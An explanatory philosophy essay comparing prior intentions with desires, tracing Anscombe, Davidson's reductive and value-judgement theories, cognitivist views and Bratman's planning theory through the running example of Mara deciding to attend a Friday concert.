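# Prior intentions and desires: commitment, stability and causal self-reflexivity

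## What is a prior intention, and what is it being compared with?

In ordinary speech, a person who intends to do something has made up her mind to do it, while a person who merely wants to do it may not have. Many philosophers of action use "prior intention" for an intention that exists before its action begins. Michael Bratman, who helped develop the idea of intentions as plans, calls this a "future-directed intention". Prior intentions are compared here with desires, which are states of wanting. The comparison matters because people often want to do something before they intend to do it, and it is not obvious what they gain when they form the intention.

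On Monday, Mara wants to go to a concert on Friday evening, but she also wants to stay at home that evening because she is tired after a long month. She knows she cannot do both, and there is nothing wrong with wanting both. On Tuesday she decides to go. She has learned nothing new about the band, she is no less tired, and staying at home still appeals to her. If a friend asked whether she was going, her honest answer on Monday would be that she would like to, and on Tuesday it would be "I'm going." But she has not bought a ticket or done anything else that someone could observe.

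### Three uses of one word

Mara's state on Tuesday is only one of the things people mean by "intention". In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) discusses the subject under three heads, which are the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting, meaning the intention with which someone does something. Mara expresses an intention for the future when she says on Tuesday, "I'm going to the concert on Friday". On Friday she walks to the tram stop intentionally, whereas she scuffs her shoe on the kerb by accident. She also walks there with the intention of getting to the concert hall, which is an intention in acting.

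Anscombe took the uses together because she thought a philosopher who described the concept from one use alone might well say things that were false of the others. She gave this warning in the opening lines of the book (quoted in Melamed 2020, *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*). She also thought it "implausible to say that the word is equivocal". If the word has a single meaning, we need an account of what its uses have in common. The usual answer today is that they all relate to a state of mind, intending, so that acting intentionally is, roughly, carrying out an intention.

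Intention for the future is useful to compare with desire because it can be "pure", meaning that a person can have it before doing anything to act on it. The term appears in the account of Anscombe in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Once Mara is walking to the concert on Friday, anyone can tell her apart from someone who only wishes she were at one, but on Tuesday evening there is no behaviour to distinguish them.

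Drawing on Anscombe, some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, deny that intending is a state of mind. On their view, Mara is already on the way to going, if only in a faint sense, and it supports them that on Tuesday we can naturally say "Mara is going to a concert on Friday." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the difficulties with this view. Someone can buy flour and eggs to bake next week without having begun to bake, or plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation. The hardest case is a walker who intends to take the shortest way home but has already taken a wrong turning. If he is no longer on the way to walking home by the shortest route, then intending cannot be the same as being on the way. If he still is, he is on the way to something that has become impossible, and it is hard to explain what makes the shortest route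 his goal without mentioning what he has in mind. Bratman and John Searle, whose theories of intention have shaped much of the later debate, both treat intending as a state of mind.

### Before the act and during it

A prior intention also differs from an intention in action, a distinction often credited to Searle. In *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, McDowell (2011) says that an intention in action exists while the person is acting, whereas a prior intention comes before the action and may never lead to it if she forgets, changes her mind or meets an obstacle.

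A person can have an intention in action with no prior intention behind it. On her way to the tram, Mara sees a friend across the street and waves. She had not planned to wave, because she did not know the friend would be there, but she waves on purpose, to say hello. Proust (2012) notes in *Action* that Searle's theory counts unplanned acts of this kind as intentional and gives them part of the structure of planned ones. So what Mara's decision on Tuesday adds to her wanting cannot be just the difference between doing something on purpose and doing it by accident. A prior intention also need not come from a decision. Mara may intend to lock her front door on Friday, as she does every day, without ever having thought about it.

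It is less clear what happens to the prior intention when the time to act comes. McDowell's example is a woman on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. On Searle's account, as McDowell describes it, the prior intention then starts to produce intentions in action, which aim at the movements of her limbs rather than at the crossing as a whole. Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that halfway across she still intends to go on to the other side, which is an intention about the future. Searle agreed that a shrinking part of the prior intention remains as she crosses and produces further intentions in action.

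McDowell finds this needlessly complicated and thinks there is one intention all along. It starts as an intention for the future, becomes an intention in action when she notices the light change, and continues as she completes more of the crossing. She only needs to be able to keep track of the time and of how far she has got. McDowell's account is simpler and closer to how people talk, though Searle could reply that he wanted to explain how a decision makes limbs move, which people don't try to do in ordinary talk. The comparison with desire doesn't depend much on who is right, because on either account Mara has an intention between Tuesday and Friday that she did not have on Monday.

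### Two senses of wanting

Desire, the other side of the comparison, needs some care because "want" is ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, starts from a story by Justin Gosling. A man has worked indoors all morning and badly wants a walk in the fresh air. Just as he gets up, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and depends on his company. He goes with a sinking heart and spends the afternoon there. Afterwards he will say that he did not want to go at all. A bystander might answer that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted the walk.

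Both seem to be right, and Heathwood concludes that they mean different things by "want". He also borrows a shorter argument from Derek Parfit. Someone planning a day out with a friend can sensibly say, "I don't want us to do what I want, I want us to do what you want." If "want" had only one sense, this would be a contradiction.

In the broad sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, for any reason, including duty. Heathwood calls this behavioural desire, and its strength depends on what she would choose. In the felt sense, she wants only what attracts her, such as what she looks forward to or views with some enthusiasm. About a dozen philosophers have made roughly this distinction under various names. David Lewis called the two kinds "cold" and "warm" desire.

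The broad sense of "desire" is close to the theory that most philosophers hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, so a woman who craves a mango but cannot face going to the shop still wants one. Other theories treat desire as a disposition to take pleasure in a thing, and these fit the felt sense better.

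Distinguishing the two senses of desire largely settles whether someone can intend to do what they do not want to do. If Mara had decided to go to the concert only because her brother was playing and she had promised him, and she dreaded the noise, she would intend to go but could truthfully say that she did not want to. She would lack felt desire, but she would still be disposed to get herself to the hall, which is all the broad sense requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes a consensus that intending to do something entails wanting to do it in this motivational sense.

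The consensus is less significant than it looks, because if broad desire includes anything that moves a person to act, it could hardly exclude intentions. Philosophers use "pro-attitude" for any state that favours an action or an outcome, whether a wish, a craving, a long-term goal or an intention. Almost everyone accepts that an intention is a pro-attitude and involves wanting, but philosophers disagree about whether it involves anything else.

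Wanting to do something does not entail intending to do it. On Monday Mara wanted to go and wanted to stay, but she intended neither. Perhaps she would have picked the concert if someone had made her choose then, in which case it was already what she most wanted in Heathwood's behavioural sense, but she had not chosen it. Desires also range more widely than intentions. Mara can want the rain to hold off on Friday or wish she had never taken up the violin, but what she intends is normally something for her to do.

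### Aboutness, fit and satisfaction

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the power of mental states to be about things, not the property of being intended. Searle writes it with a capital I to prevent confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. The modern debate goes back to Franz Brentano, who made intentionality the mark of the mental in 1874. Mara's belief that the concert starts at eight, her desire to hear it and her worry that the tickets will sell out are all about the concert. An intention is another state of this kind. Intentionality therefore doesn't distinguish Mara's state of mind on Monday from her state of mind on Tuesday, since both are about the same evening.

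A state that is about something can match the world or fail to. Its conditions of satisfaction are what must be true for it to match. Mara's belief is satisfied if the concert starts at eight, her desire if she hears it, and her intention if she carries it out.

Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, which is whether the attitude or the world should change when the two don't match. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, finds the notion already in Anscombe, but thinks Searle did most to spread it. In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. If the shopper comes home without something on his list, the mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd to change the list afterwards. If the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the mistake is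 in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list. When Mara finds out that the concert starts at nine, she should change her mind about the time. Desires and intentions are like the shopper's list. If she ends up at home on Friday, that does not show that her desire to go was mistaken.

Kissine objects to this explanation of direction of fit. Suppose Mara believes on Tuesday that Friday will be dry, and also wants it to be dry, and then it rains. The world matches neither her belief nor her desire. Kissine argues that it is only a metaphor to say that the "responsibility" for the mismatch lies with her in the case of the belief and with the world in the case of the desire. He has a point, and a full theory would have to replace the metaphor. But the rough idea is enough to show that intention has the same direction of fit as desire, so direction of fit cannot distinguish Mara's decision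 from what she wanted the day before.

Prior intentions and desires might differ in their conditions of satisfaction. If Mara's friends drive her to the concert on Friday after telling her they are all going to dinner, she gets what she wanted, but it is much less clear that she has done what she decided to do. Kissine illustrates Searle's view with two examples. Someone who wants a glass of water needs only to get the water, wherever it comes from. But someone who intends to raise his arm does not carry out that intention if another person hoists the arm with a rope and pulley.

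### What changed on Tuesday

Philosophers have made several proposals about what Mara has on Tuesday that she lacked on Monday. One is that she has settled what to do on Friday, and will stop weighing the concert against a quiet evening unless something reopens the question. Bratman adds that the rest of her planning must now fit her decision, so she has to find a way of getting a ticket and cannot accept a dinner invitation for the same evening without changing her plans. Her intention should also be more stable than her desires were, and survive a tired Thursday that could easily have led her to stay home if she had still been undecided. For Margaret Gilbert, the main difference is that Mara has put herself under a constraint, which lasts until she herself changes her mind. Searle holds that her intention, unlike her desire, is satisfied only if the intention itself helps cause her to go.

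## Is an intention anything more than a desire combined with a belief?

All the proposals about what Mara gained on Tuesday assume that she gained something, which a sceptic might doubt. She wanted to hear the band, and she believed that going to the hall on Friday was the way to hear it. Perhaps her intention is just those two states, suitably arranged. Philosophers call this view reductive because it reduces intentions to desires and beliefs. If it is right, deciding adds no new kind of state to a person's mind.

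### Davidson's first theory

Davidson's 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gave the reductive view its modern form. He argues that someone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the "primary reason" for the action and holds that it also causes the action. In one of his later examples, a cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving the taste. She wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it, and this desire and belief cause her to add it.

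Davidson needs the claim about causes because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. The cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but add the sage because she mistook it for parsley. Her desire and belief would make sense of adding sage, but they wouldn't be why she added it. The desire and belief must also cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson came to think that nobody could define the right way without circularity.

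On this theory, the words "the intention of improving the taste" describe the cook's action more fully by mentioning her reason. They do not name anything in her mind. Davidson calls the phrase syncategorematic, which means that it has meaning only as part of a longer expression, like "sake" in "for her sake". The theory is attractive because it needs only desires, beliefs and actions. Some earlier philosophers had explained deliberate action by acts of will, which were themselves mysterious.

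### Intending without acting

In 1963 Davidson assumed that intention for the future would be easy to explain once he had explained acting with an intention. By 1978 he thought it the hardest to explain of the uses of "intention" that Anscombe had distinguished, and the one on which the others depend. The difficulty was "pure intending", as when a person intends to build a squirrel house but has done nothing about it and may never do so. His 1963 theory explained an intention by redescribing an action, but pure intending involves no action.

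Davidson argued that pure intending is too common to be treated as an exception to the 1963 theory. His example was someone writing the word "action". While forming the "a", she already intends to write the "c", and her attitude to the whole word seems no different from the one she had a moment before she began. Almost everything people do takes time, so if pure intending is a state of mind, people are in that state during nearly all their intentional actions, and the 1963 theory left it out.

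Davidson then considered whether an intention might be some more familiar state. Forming an intention could count as an action, but this tells us very little about the state that results. It is also unlike making oneself a promise, since a person who changes her mind does not normally owe herself an apology. He rejected the idea that an intention is a belief about what one will do, and cognitivists have been answering his arguments ever since. Wanting came closest, but people want far more than they intend. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more.

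Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of value judgement. Wanting something sweet corresponds to the judgement that eating a particular thing would be desirable in so far as it is sweet. Without that qualification, a person who liked sweets and feared poison would have to conclude that eating a poisoned sweet was both desirable and undesirable. Davidson calls these qualified judgements "prima facie". But it is not reasonable to do something merely because it has one attractive feature. A person who acts has also judged that the feature was enough to act on, and this judgement is unqualified, or "all-out". In 1978 he identified an intention for the future with an all-out judgement that an action of a certain kind is desirable, given what the person believes about the future.

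Because of the reference to her beliefs, Mara only has to approve of going to the concert on the sort of Friday she expects, not of going even with a high fever. She does not have to build these expectations into her intention as conditions, and she could not include them all, because countless things might make going a bad idea.

By this point Davidson had stopped reducing intentions to desires and beliefs. He now treated intentions as distinct states, though he still thought they belonged to the same family as desires, since value judgements express both. He also thought that an intention "does not need to be anything like a resolve or a commitment", which Bratman disputed.

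### Two bookshops

Bratman's main objection, from 1985, concerns a man who can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home but not at both, and who thinks neither stop would be better. This is a version of the old puzzle about Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. People do not usually get stuck like this, and the man picks a shop and goes there.

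The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention shows that such cases are a problem for Davidson's theory on either of two readings of an all-out judgement. If the judgement ranks an action above every alternative, the man cannot intend to stop at either shop, because he does not think either stop is the best. If it is only a judgement that the action is no worse than the alternatives, he can intend to stop at the first shop. But he makes the same judgement about the second shop, so he intends to stop there too, although he knows that he cannot do both.

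There would be nothing wrong with wanting to do both. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that he can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, even though he knows he has time for only one. It would be irrational for him to intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that he could carry out. So the weakened judgement resembles a desire in just the way that desires differ from intentions.

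Eugene Chislenko has defended the stricter version of Davidson's theory. He thinks a person with two equally good options can let himself drift until one stands out. The ass wanders closer to one bale, judges it better because it is nearer, and eats. This works when the options are so alike that any small advantage breaks the tie, but not when they are good in very different ways, which philosophers describe as "on a par". Mara might think that neither the concert nor a quiet evening at home is better, and still think so if the ticket became slightly cheaper. Chislenko's reply therefore doesn't answer Bratman's objection, since Mara can still decide without judging one evening better than the other.

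### Weakness of will

Judgement and intention can also differ when one option is clearly better. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit but decide to carry on smoking. Davidson had written about such cases in 1969, using an example in which a man follows duty rather than pleasure. The man has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might spoil his night's sleep, so he judges that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed. Yet he wearily gets up and brushes them. Davidson believed that people want more whatever they judge to be better, and that they do whatever they want more if they think they are free to. The case is puzzling on these principles, which together seem to imply that the man will stay in bed.

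Davidson's solution, as Ferrero explains in *A Companion to Davidson*, was to divide the end of deliberation into two stages. The smoker first weighs her reasons and judges what they favour, all things considered. This judgement is conditional because it is about what follows from those reasons. She then has to drop the condition and judge outright that one option is better. A rational person's outright judgement matches her all-things-considered judgement. The weak-willed smoker bases her outright judgement on a single reason, such as the pleasure of a cigarette. She can therefore judge that quitting is better all things considered, and also judge outright that smoking is better, without contradicting herself.

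According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, few philosophers have accepted this. The smoker may well understand that the better option is the one the balance of reasons favours. If she also sees that the balance favours quitting, she can hardly judge outright that smoking is better, yet she may still not intend to quit. Ferrero notes that Davidson can deny that anyone forms an intention against her all-out judgement, because he identifies the intention with that judgement. But this defence rules out something that many people think they have done.

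### The strongest desire and a belief

A reductionist can avoid these troubles by leaving value out. The smoker thinks quitting is better but wants a cigarette more, and perhaps her intention follows the stronger desire. Robert Audi proposed such a theory in 1973, and Tolvanen (2019) quotes it in full in *Intentions in tension*. Roughly, a person intends to do something if and only if she believes that she will or probably will do it, wants to do it, and has no incompatible want that is at least as strong. Audi makes exceptions for wants she has temporarily forgotten or does not know she has.

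Wayne Davis replied to Audi in 1984 with a counterexample. Someone pushes John out of a helicopter above a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to, because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to scare the fish, since he would hit the water whatever he wanted. Davis therefore required the belief to depend on the desire. On his theory, a person intends to do something if her belief that she will do it is based on her desire to do it and her belief that this desire will move her to act. John's belief is based on the fact that he is falling, so he does not intend to scare the fish.

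Davis's repair handles John's case, but it gives the belief very little role in explaining action. Suppose Mara notices how much she wants to go to the concert and concludes that she will go. Her desire then leads her to the tram stop, and her belief is only a correct prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this the main defect of the theory. If believing that one will act is part of what an intention is, the belief ought to help explain the action.

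Someone can also want one option most and predict that they will take it before they have decided. Suppose that on Monday Mara already wanted the concert slightly more than the quiet evening, and knew that she nearly always goes out. She could predict that her desire would take her to the concert while she was still making up her mind. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) quotes and tries to answer a similar point from Bratman, who may most want to go to the library at noon but still be seriously considering a concert instead. Audi's formula also does not let the man choosing between bookshops intend to stop at one while he wants just as much to stop at the other, unless picking a shop somehow makes him want it more.

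### The best case for reduction

In a 1998 paper, Michael Ridge tried to explain settling by adding to the usual desire and belief a desire not to deliberate any more about the matter unless new and relevant information turns up. Sinhababu, also a reductionist, thinks this misdescribes what deciding is like. Desires direct our attention to whatever might satisfy or frustrate them, so a person who wanted not to deliberate would keep checking whether she was deliberating, whereas people usually just stop. And someone with a free afternoon might not mind going over the question again, although she has already formed her intention.

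Sinhababu's own account sets three conditions for an intention. In Mara's case, the first is that she wants to hear the band. The second is that she believes Friday evening will come and that setting off for the hall then will make her more likely to hear them. The third is that if she believed Friday evening had arrived, this desire and belief would start her moving without further practical reasoning. How strongly they would move her depends on the strength of the desire multiplied by how much she thinks setting off would raise her chances. She need not think she will probably succeed. A basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second intends to score, though she knows such shots rarely go in.

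Sinhababu then takes up the facts about intention that Bratman thought no reductive theory could explain. His theory easily explains why intentions control what people do, because desires move people to act when they see a way of getting what they want. It also explains fairly easily why people reason from their intentions to further plans. Someone who wants to get to the library starts thinking about how to get there, and so looks at the bus timetable. Sinhababu thinks there is little to explain about why people do not keep reconsidering their decisions, since they do not keep reconsidering their beliefs either unless something makes them.

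It is harder to explain why people who intend one thing normally don't also intend things that conflict with it. Sinhababu answers that people who intend to do something usually believe they will do it, and that beliefs about the future limit what anyone can plan. A man who believes he will not be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then. Similarly, a man who believes he will be in the library at noon will not plan to be somewhere else then.

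Sinhababu also explains well why some intentions are steadier than others. In one of his cases, Susie has thought everything through and intends to leave her boyfriend tonight. She knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Seeing and hearing something we want strengthens our desire for it, so a desire that was the weaker one beforehand can become the stronger one when its object is present. A politician's desire for universal health care does not vary like this, and her intention to bring it about can last for years.

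Tolvanen defends Sinhababu against several older objections but criticizes the third condition, which concerns what Mara would do if she believed that Friday evening had come. Sinhababu admits in a note that he would rather describe a disposition but does not know how to do so without changing the results in ordinary cases. He worries that the imagined event might alter the state it is supposed to test. On Tuesday Mara certainly intends to go, but if she came to believe then that it was already Friday evening, she might be too alarmed about the missing days to go anywhere.

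A deeper difficulty is that the condition requires Mara to act "without further practical reasoning", which is very close to saying that she has settled the matter. Sinhababu can fairly reply that any reduction has to say how its parts fit together. But Mara already had the desire and the belief on Monday, so on his theory she gained only their arrangement on Tuesday, and that is what Bratman wanted explained.

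The account of conflicting intentions is weaker. It depends on people believing they will do what they intend, but Sinhababu's basketball player does not believe she will score, so the account does not rule out her also intending something she could do only if she missed. He also allows that people sometimes have clashing intentions, as when a man intends to stay at a film until eight and to be at a restaurant at seven. He thinks this is as rare as having contradictory beliefs, and for the same reason. Bratman claimed that it is irrational. Sinhababu says he is not offering an account of what makes action rational, so on this point he has explained less than Bratman asked for.

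He thinks a desire and a belief arranged in this way are enough for an intention in any creature, but he claims only that human intentions are in fact made this way. He accepts that people could build artificial intelligences on Bratman's model, whose intentions would not be made of beliefs and desires.

### Intention as a kind of belief

Cognitivists about intention start from belief instead. When Mara's friend asks about Friday, she says "I'm going", which sounds like a statement of fact about the future. Paul Grice noticed in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not." Both observations make sense if intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. Many cognitivists also hope to show that the rational demands on intentions come from the demands on beliefs.

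The theory can explain something about the will only if the belief plays a larger role than it did for Davis. In 1989 David Velleman proposed that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation. He thought that people want to understand what they are doing, so once Mara expects to go to the concert, she has a motive to go, because she would not understand her own behaviour if she stayed at home. Bratman objected that this gives people just as much motive to fulfil expectations that are not intentions, but someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word does not feel drawn to do it.

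Gilbert Harman at first held that an intention is a belief that a person reaches by practical reasoning, but people also form intentions on a whim, without such reasoning. He later described it as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate action. Kieran Setiya, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on intention, defends a similar view. On this view, someone who expects to trip on a step does not thereby intend to trip, because the expectation does not guide their action. It is less clear why some beliefs about the future can guide and motivate action when most cannot.

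Davidson thought the strongest argument against cognitivism was that reasons to do something differ from reasons to believe that one will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to take in some of the mainsail, because otherwise the boat may capsize. The squall and the danger are good reasons to shorten the sail, but in themselves they are no evidence that she will do it. That would require knowing something about her, such as whether she has noticed the squall and minds capsizing. Velleman denies that the two sorts of reason are really different. Other cognitivists accept the difference and say that an intention is a special belief, which a person can form for practical reasons.

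Grice had already warned that if people may believe that they will do something without prior evidence, deciding becomes "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman answer that the decision itself provides the evidence. Once Mara has decided to go, and knows that she usually does what she decides to do, she has good grounds for believing that she will go. Critics reply that a man at the edge of a chasm could argue in the same way. He has no evidence that he can jump across, but he knows that if he believed he could, he would succeed. Few people would call it reasonable for him to form that belief. Setiya suggests that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence when they know how to do the thing in question. Mara knows how to get to a concert, but the man has no such skill.

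Other critics give examples of intention without belief. In Davidson's best-known case, a man presses hard on his pen because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He does not know whether he is succeeding. If all ten are legible, he has made ten copies intentionally, and it seems clear that he intended to. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds the case of a man who intends to post some bills on his way to work. He knows he is forgetful and does not believe he will post them.

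A cognitivist can say that these men intend only to try. But if only nine copies came out, the first man would surely think that he had tried but had not done what he intended. And the forgetful man may not even believe that he will try, because he is likely to walk past the postbox without thinking of the bills. Some cognitivists answer instead that the first man does know that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know that she is crossing a road without knowing whether she will reach the other side. This answer helps less with the forgetful man, because he has not started acting yet.

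Perhaps the two men have left out a condition. Grice imagined someone who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said "if I am not in prison". Davidson replied that this condition would not be enough, because the man might also fall ill, change his mind or miss his train. If he tried to cover every case, he would end up intending to go unless something stopped him, from which we learn almost nothing about what he believes will happen. Davidson allowed that some intentions really are conditional. Someone may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud, and the noise would then be her reason for leaving. Prison, by contrast, would prevent the man from going to the concert without giving him a reason to miss it.

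Setiya responds by requiring less than belief. He holds that someone who does a thing intentionally either believes that she is doing it, is more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or does it by doing other things that meet this condition. This fits the man with the bills, who is more likely to post them than he would be without the intention. Sinhababu offers a counterexample. Bridget often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard falsely convinces her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will sit still and only seem to herself to be bouncing. Then a demon arrives that eats anyone who is not bouncing. She bounces on purpose to save her life, and immediately becomes almost certain that she is not bouncing.

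Setiya had anticipated cases like this. He said we should compare the person's confidence with what it would be if she had no intention and her automatic habits were also switched off. Sinhababu objects that Bridget's fidgeting would have continued even if she had not formed the intention, so there is no good reason to switch it off. Setiya claims that the connection between intentional action and confidence is necessary, so one possible exception is enough to refute him, even one as far-fetched as this.

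The forgetful man is a more ordinary problem. Even if intending to post the bills makes him more confident that he will, he may think they will probably still be in his pocket when he gets to work. He has decided to post them as firmly as Mara has decided to go to the concert, although she is sure she will go and he seriously doubts he will post them.

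## What does an intention settle, and what does it then demand?

The forgetful man doubts that he will post his bills, but he has a plan for posting them. He puts them in his coat, takes the road that passes the postbox and turns down a lift from a colleague who drives another way. Someone who merely wished the bills were posted would not need to do any of this. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) explains intention through such facts. He asks what intentions for the future normally lead people to think and do, and what standards those intentions should meet, rather than which desires and beliefs make up an intention. Philosophers call the result the planning theory of intention.

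### Why people decide in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons for deciding before the moment of acting. First, thinking takes time and effort, so people can do only a limited amount on the spot. If Mara decides on Tuesday, when she has a free hour, that hour's thought can guide what she does on Friday, when she will be rushing home from work. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A friend can arrange to meet Mara outside the hall only if he can count on her being there, and she will ask to leave work early only if she expects to need to.

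Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, add that things keep changing while a person thinks. The longer Mara spends comparing possible Friday evenings, the more likely it is that the facts she started from no longer hold, perhaps because the concert has sold out. She also can't foresee everything about a day that is far off, so planning it in detail is often wasted effort. People with limited time and knowledge therefore do best to decide some things early and leave the rest open.

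### Three marks of intention

On Bratman's theory, intentions are pro-attitudes that control conduct, resist reconsideration, and give people a starting point for further reasoning.

An intention controls conduct in the sense that if Mara still intends to go on Friday evening, sees that it is time to leave, and nothing gets in her way, she will normally set off, or at least try to. We could not expect this if she only wanted to go. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, describes someone who wants to see a film tonight and knows that the local cinema is showing it. When the time comes, she still wants to see it but has settled on reading a novel. Nothing has gone wrong with her desire, which competed with others for influence over what she did. If she had still intended to see the film when it began, and had stayed in her chair, her failure to go would need explaining.

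Mara's intention resists reconsideration because she now treats Friday as settled, though it is hard to say how much would have to change before she should think again. Alonso writes that "desire settles nothing", and if Mara only wanted to go, she could still reopen the question every hour.

Once Mara has decided to go to the concert hall, she can work out how to get there. It would be odd to spend an evening planning the best route while she was still wondering whether to go. Sinhababu thinks desire is enough to start this kind of reasoning, and it often is, but an intention can require it when a desire does not. A person who wants to see Japan for forty years and never looks up a flight has made no mistake, but she would be making one if she intended to go next month and never looked one up.

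### Plans with gaps in them

Most intentions belong to larger plans. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) quotes Bratman's remark that plans are "intentions writ large" and explains that they are hierarchical. A traveller who intends to go to Japan also has to buy tickets and book a hotel, and she intends to do these things for the sake of the trip. She can therefore change hotels and keep the trip, but if she gives up the trip, she no longer needs the hotel. Makowski adds that some intentions, such as the intention to have a glass of wine, are too simple to count as plans.

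Plans are also partial, and Bratman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. A lecturer may have planned her morning and when she will collect her child from school, but nothing for the time between. She may also have settled on an end but not the means, as when she intends to buy a book on her way back from the lecture but has not thought about how to pay for it. The second kind of gap gives her some freedom. If she plans to spend all her cash on lunch, she cannot also plan to pay for the book in cash, but she can still plan to buy it.

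### From Tuesday to Friday

On Tuesday evening, Mara's plan includes almost nothing except going to the concert. She has no ticket and has not thought about how to get there. These were not problems on Monday, when buying a ticket was only one of countless things she might have done that week. Now that she plans to go, she has to solve them, and she can ignore most of the other things she might have thought about.

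Her earlier plans also limit which solutions she considers. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. A taxi and a bus would both fit in after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Bratman says that prior intentions provide a "filter of admissibility". The agent still uses her desires and beliefs to weigh options, but only the options that pass the filter.

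On Wednesday a colleague invites Mara to dinner on Friday at eight. She would enjoy the dinner, perhaps as much as the concert, but she cannot go to both. As long as she treats the concert as settled, she does not weigh one against the other, and she suggests Saturday instead. The filter depends on what she believes as well as on what she intends. A dinner at six in a restaurant next to the hall would pass, because she would believe she could go to both.

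On Thursday she buys a ticket. She hasn't decided whether to take a tram or a taxi, because that depends on the weather and when she leaves work, and she doesn't need to decide yet. Friday evening is dry and she leaves work in good time, so she walks to the tram stop. If the trams weren't running, she would look for a taxi to the same hall. Before she sets out, her intention mostly influences her thinking, and a theory that starts from the moment of action can easily miss that influence.

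The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that value judgements of the kind Davidson described could also play part of this role. Mara could reason from "I ought to go" to "I ought to buy a ticket", so Bratman was a little unfair to accuse Davidson of neglecting the use of intentions in further reasoning. The filter is harder for Davidson to explain. If Mara thinks the dinner and the concert would be equally good, her opinion of their value gives her no ground for ruling out the dinner; she rules it out because she has already decided on the concert.

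### What rationality requires of a plan

Bratman also thinks intentions are subject to rational demands, and that a person who fails to meet them is open to criticism. One of these demands is means-end coherence. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, says roughly that rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then you intend that means.

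The demand covers only the means you need to intend, and a necessary means may not be one of them. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, illustrates this with two examples from John Broome, who took the second from Frances Kamm. In the first, a traveller has to wake at six to catch a flight to Venice, but he need not intend to, because his neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning. In the second, a doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain, which she can do only with a dose of morphine that she knows will kill him. She also intends to admit a new patient, but every bed is full, and she can free one only by killing an existing patient. Killing a patient is therefore a necessary means to admitting the new one, and she will do it herself, but she need not intend it because it will happen anyway as a side effect of relieving the pain.

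The demand also allows delay, since Bratman requires Mara to fill in her plan only as far as she thinks is necessary at the time. If she believes tickets will still be available on Thursday, she is not irrational to have none on Tuesday.

Suppose, though, that ticket sales close at midnight on Thursday. At ten to twelve Mara still intends to go and knows that this is her last chance to buy a ticket, but she does not intend to buy one. She can resolve this conflict by buying a ticket or by giving up the concert, but she cannot rationally keep her intention and her belief and let midnight pass. Philosophers say that a demand like this has "wide scope", because it forbids a combination of attitudes without singling out the one that has to change. Mara's intention to go therefore does not imply that she ought to buy a ticket. She also cannot resolve the conflict by persuading herself that there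 will be tickets at the door, unless she has some evidence for it.

The second demand is plan consistency. In its stronger form, it requires that a person could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs were true. Mara would violate it if she intended to go to both the dinner and the concert, given what she believes about when and where they are. Bratman thinks this demand is much safer than the cognitivist's claim that people believe they will do what they intend. The forgetful man does not believe that he will post his bills, but he does not believe that he won't either, so his intention is consistent with his beliefs. If he were sure that he would fail, he might still intend to post them, but Bratman would call him irrational.

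The third demand, agglomeration, is that intentions should combine into a single plan. If it is rational for Mara to intend to go to the concert on Friday and rational for her to intend to visit her brother on Saturday, it should be rational for her to intend to do both. Bratman used this demand in 1984 against the idea that intending to do something includes believing that one will probably do it. Suppose Mara thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of doing each, and that the two are independent. She can rationally believe of each that she will probably do it, but her chance of doing both is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). On that theory, each intention could be rational while the intention to do both was not.

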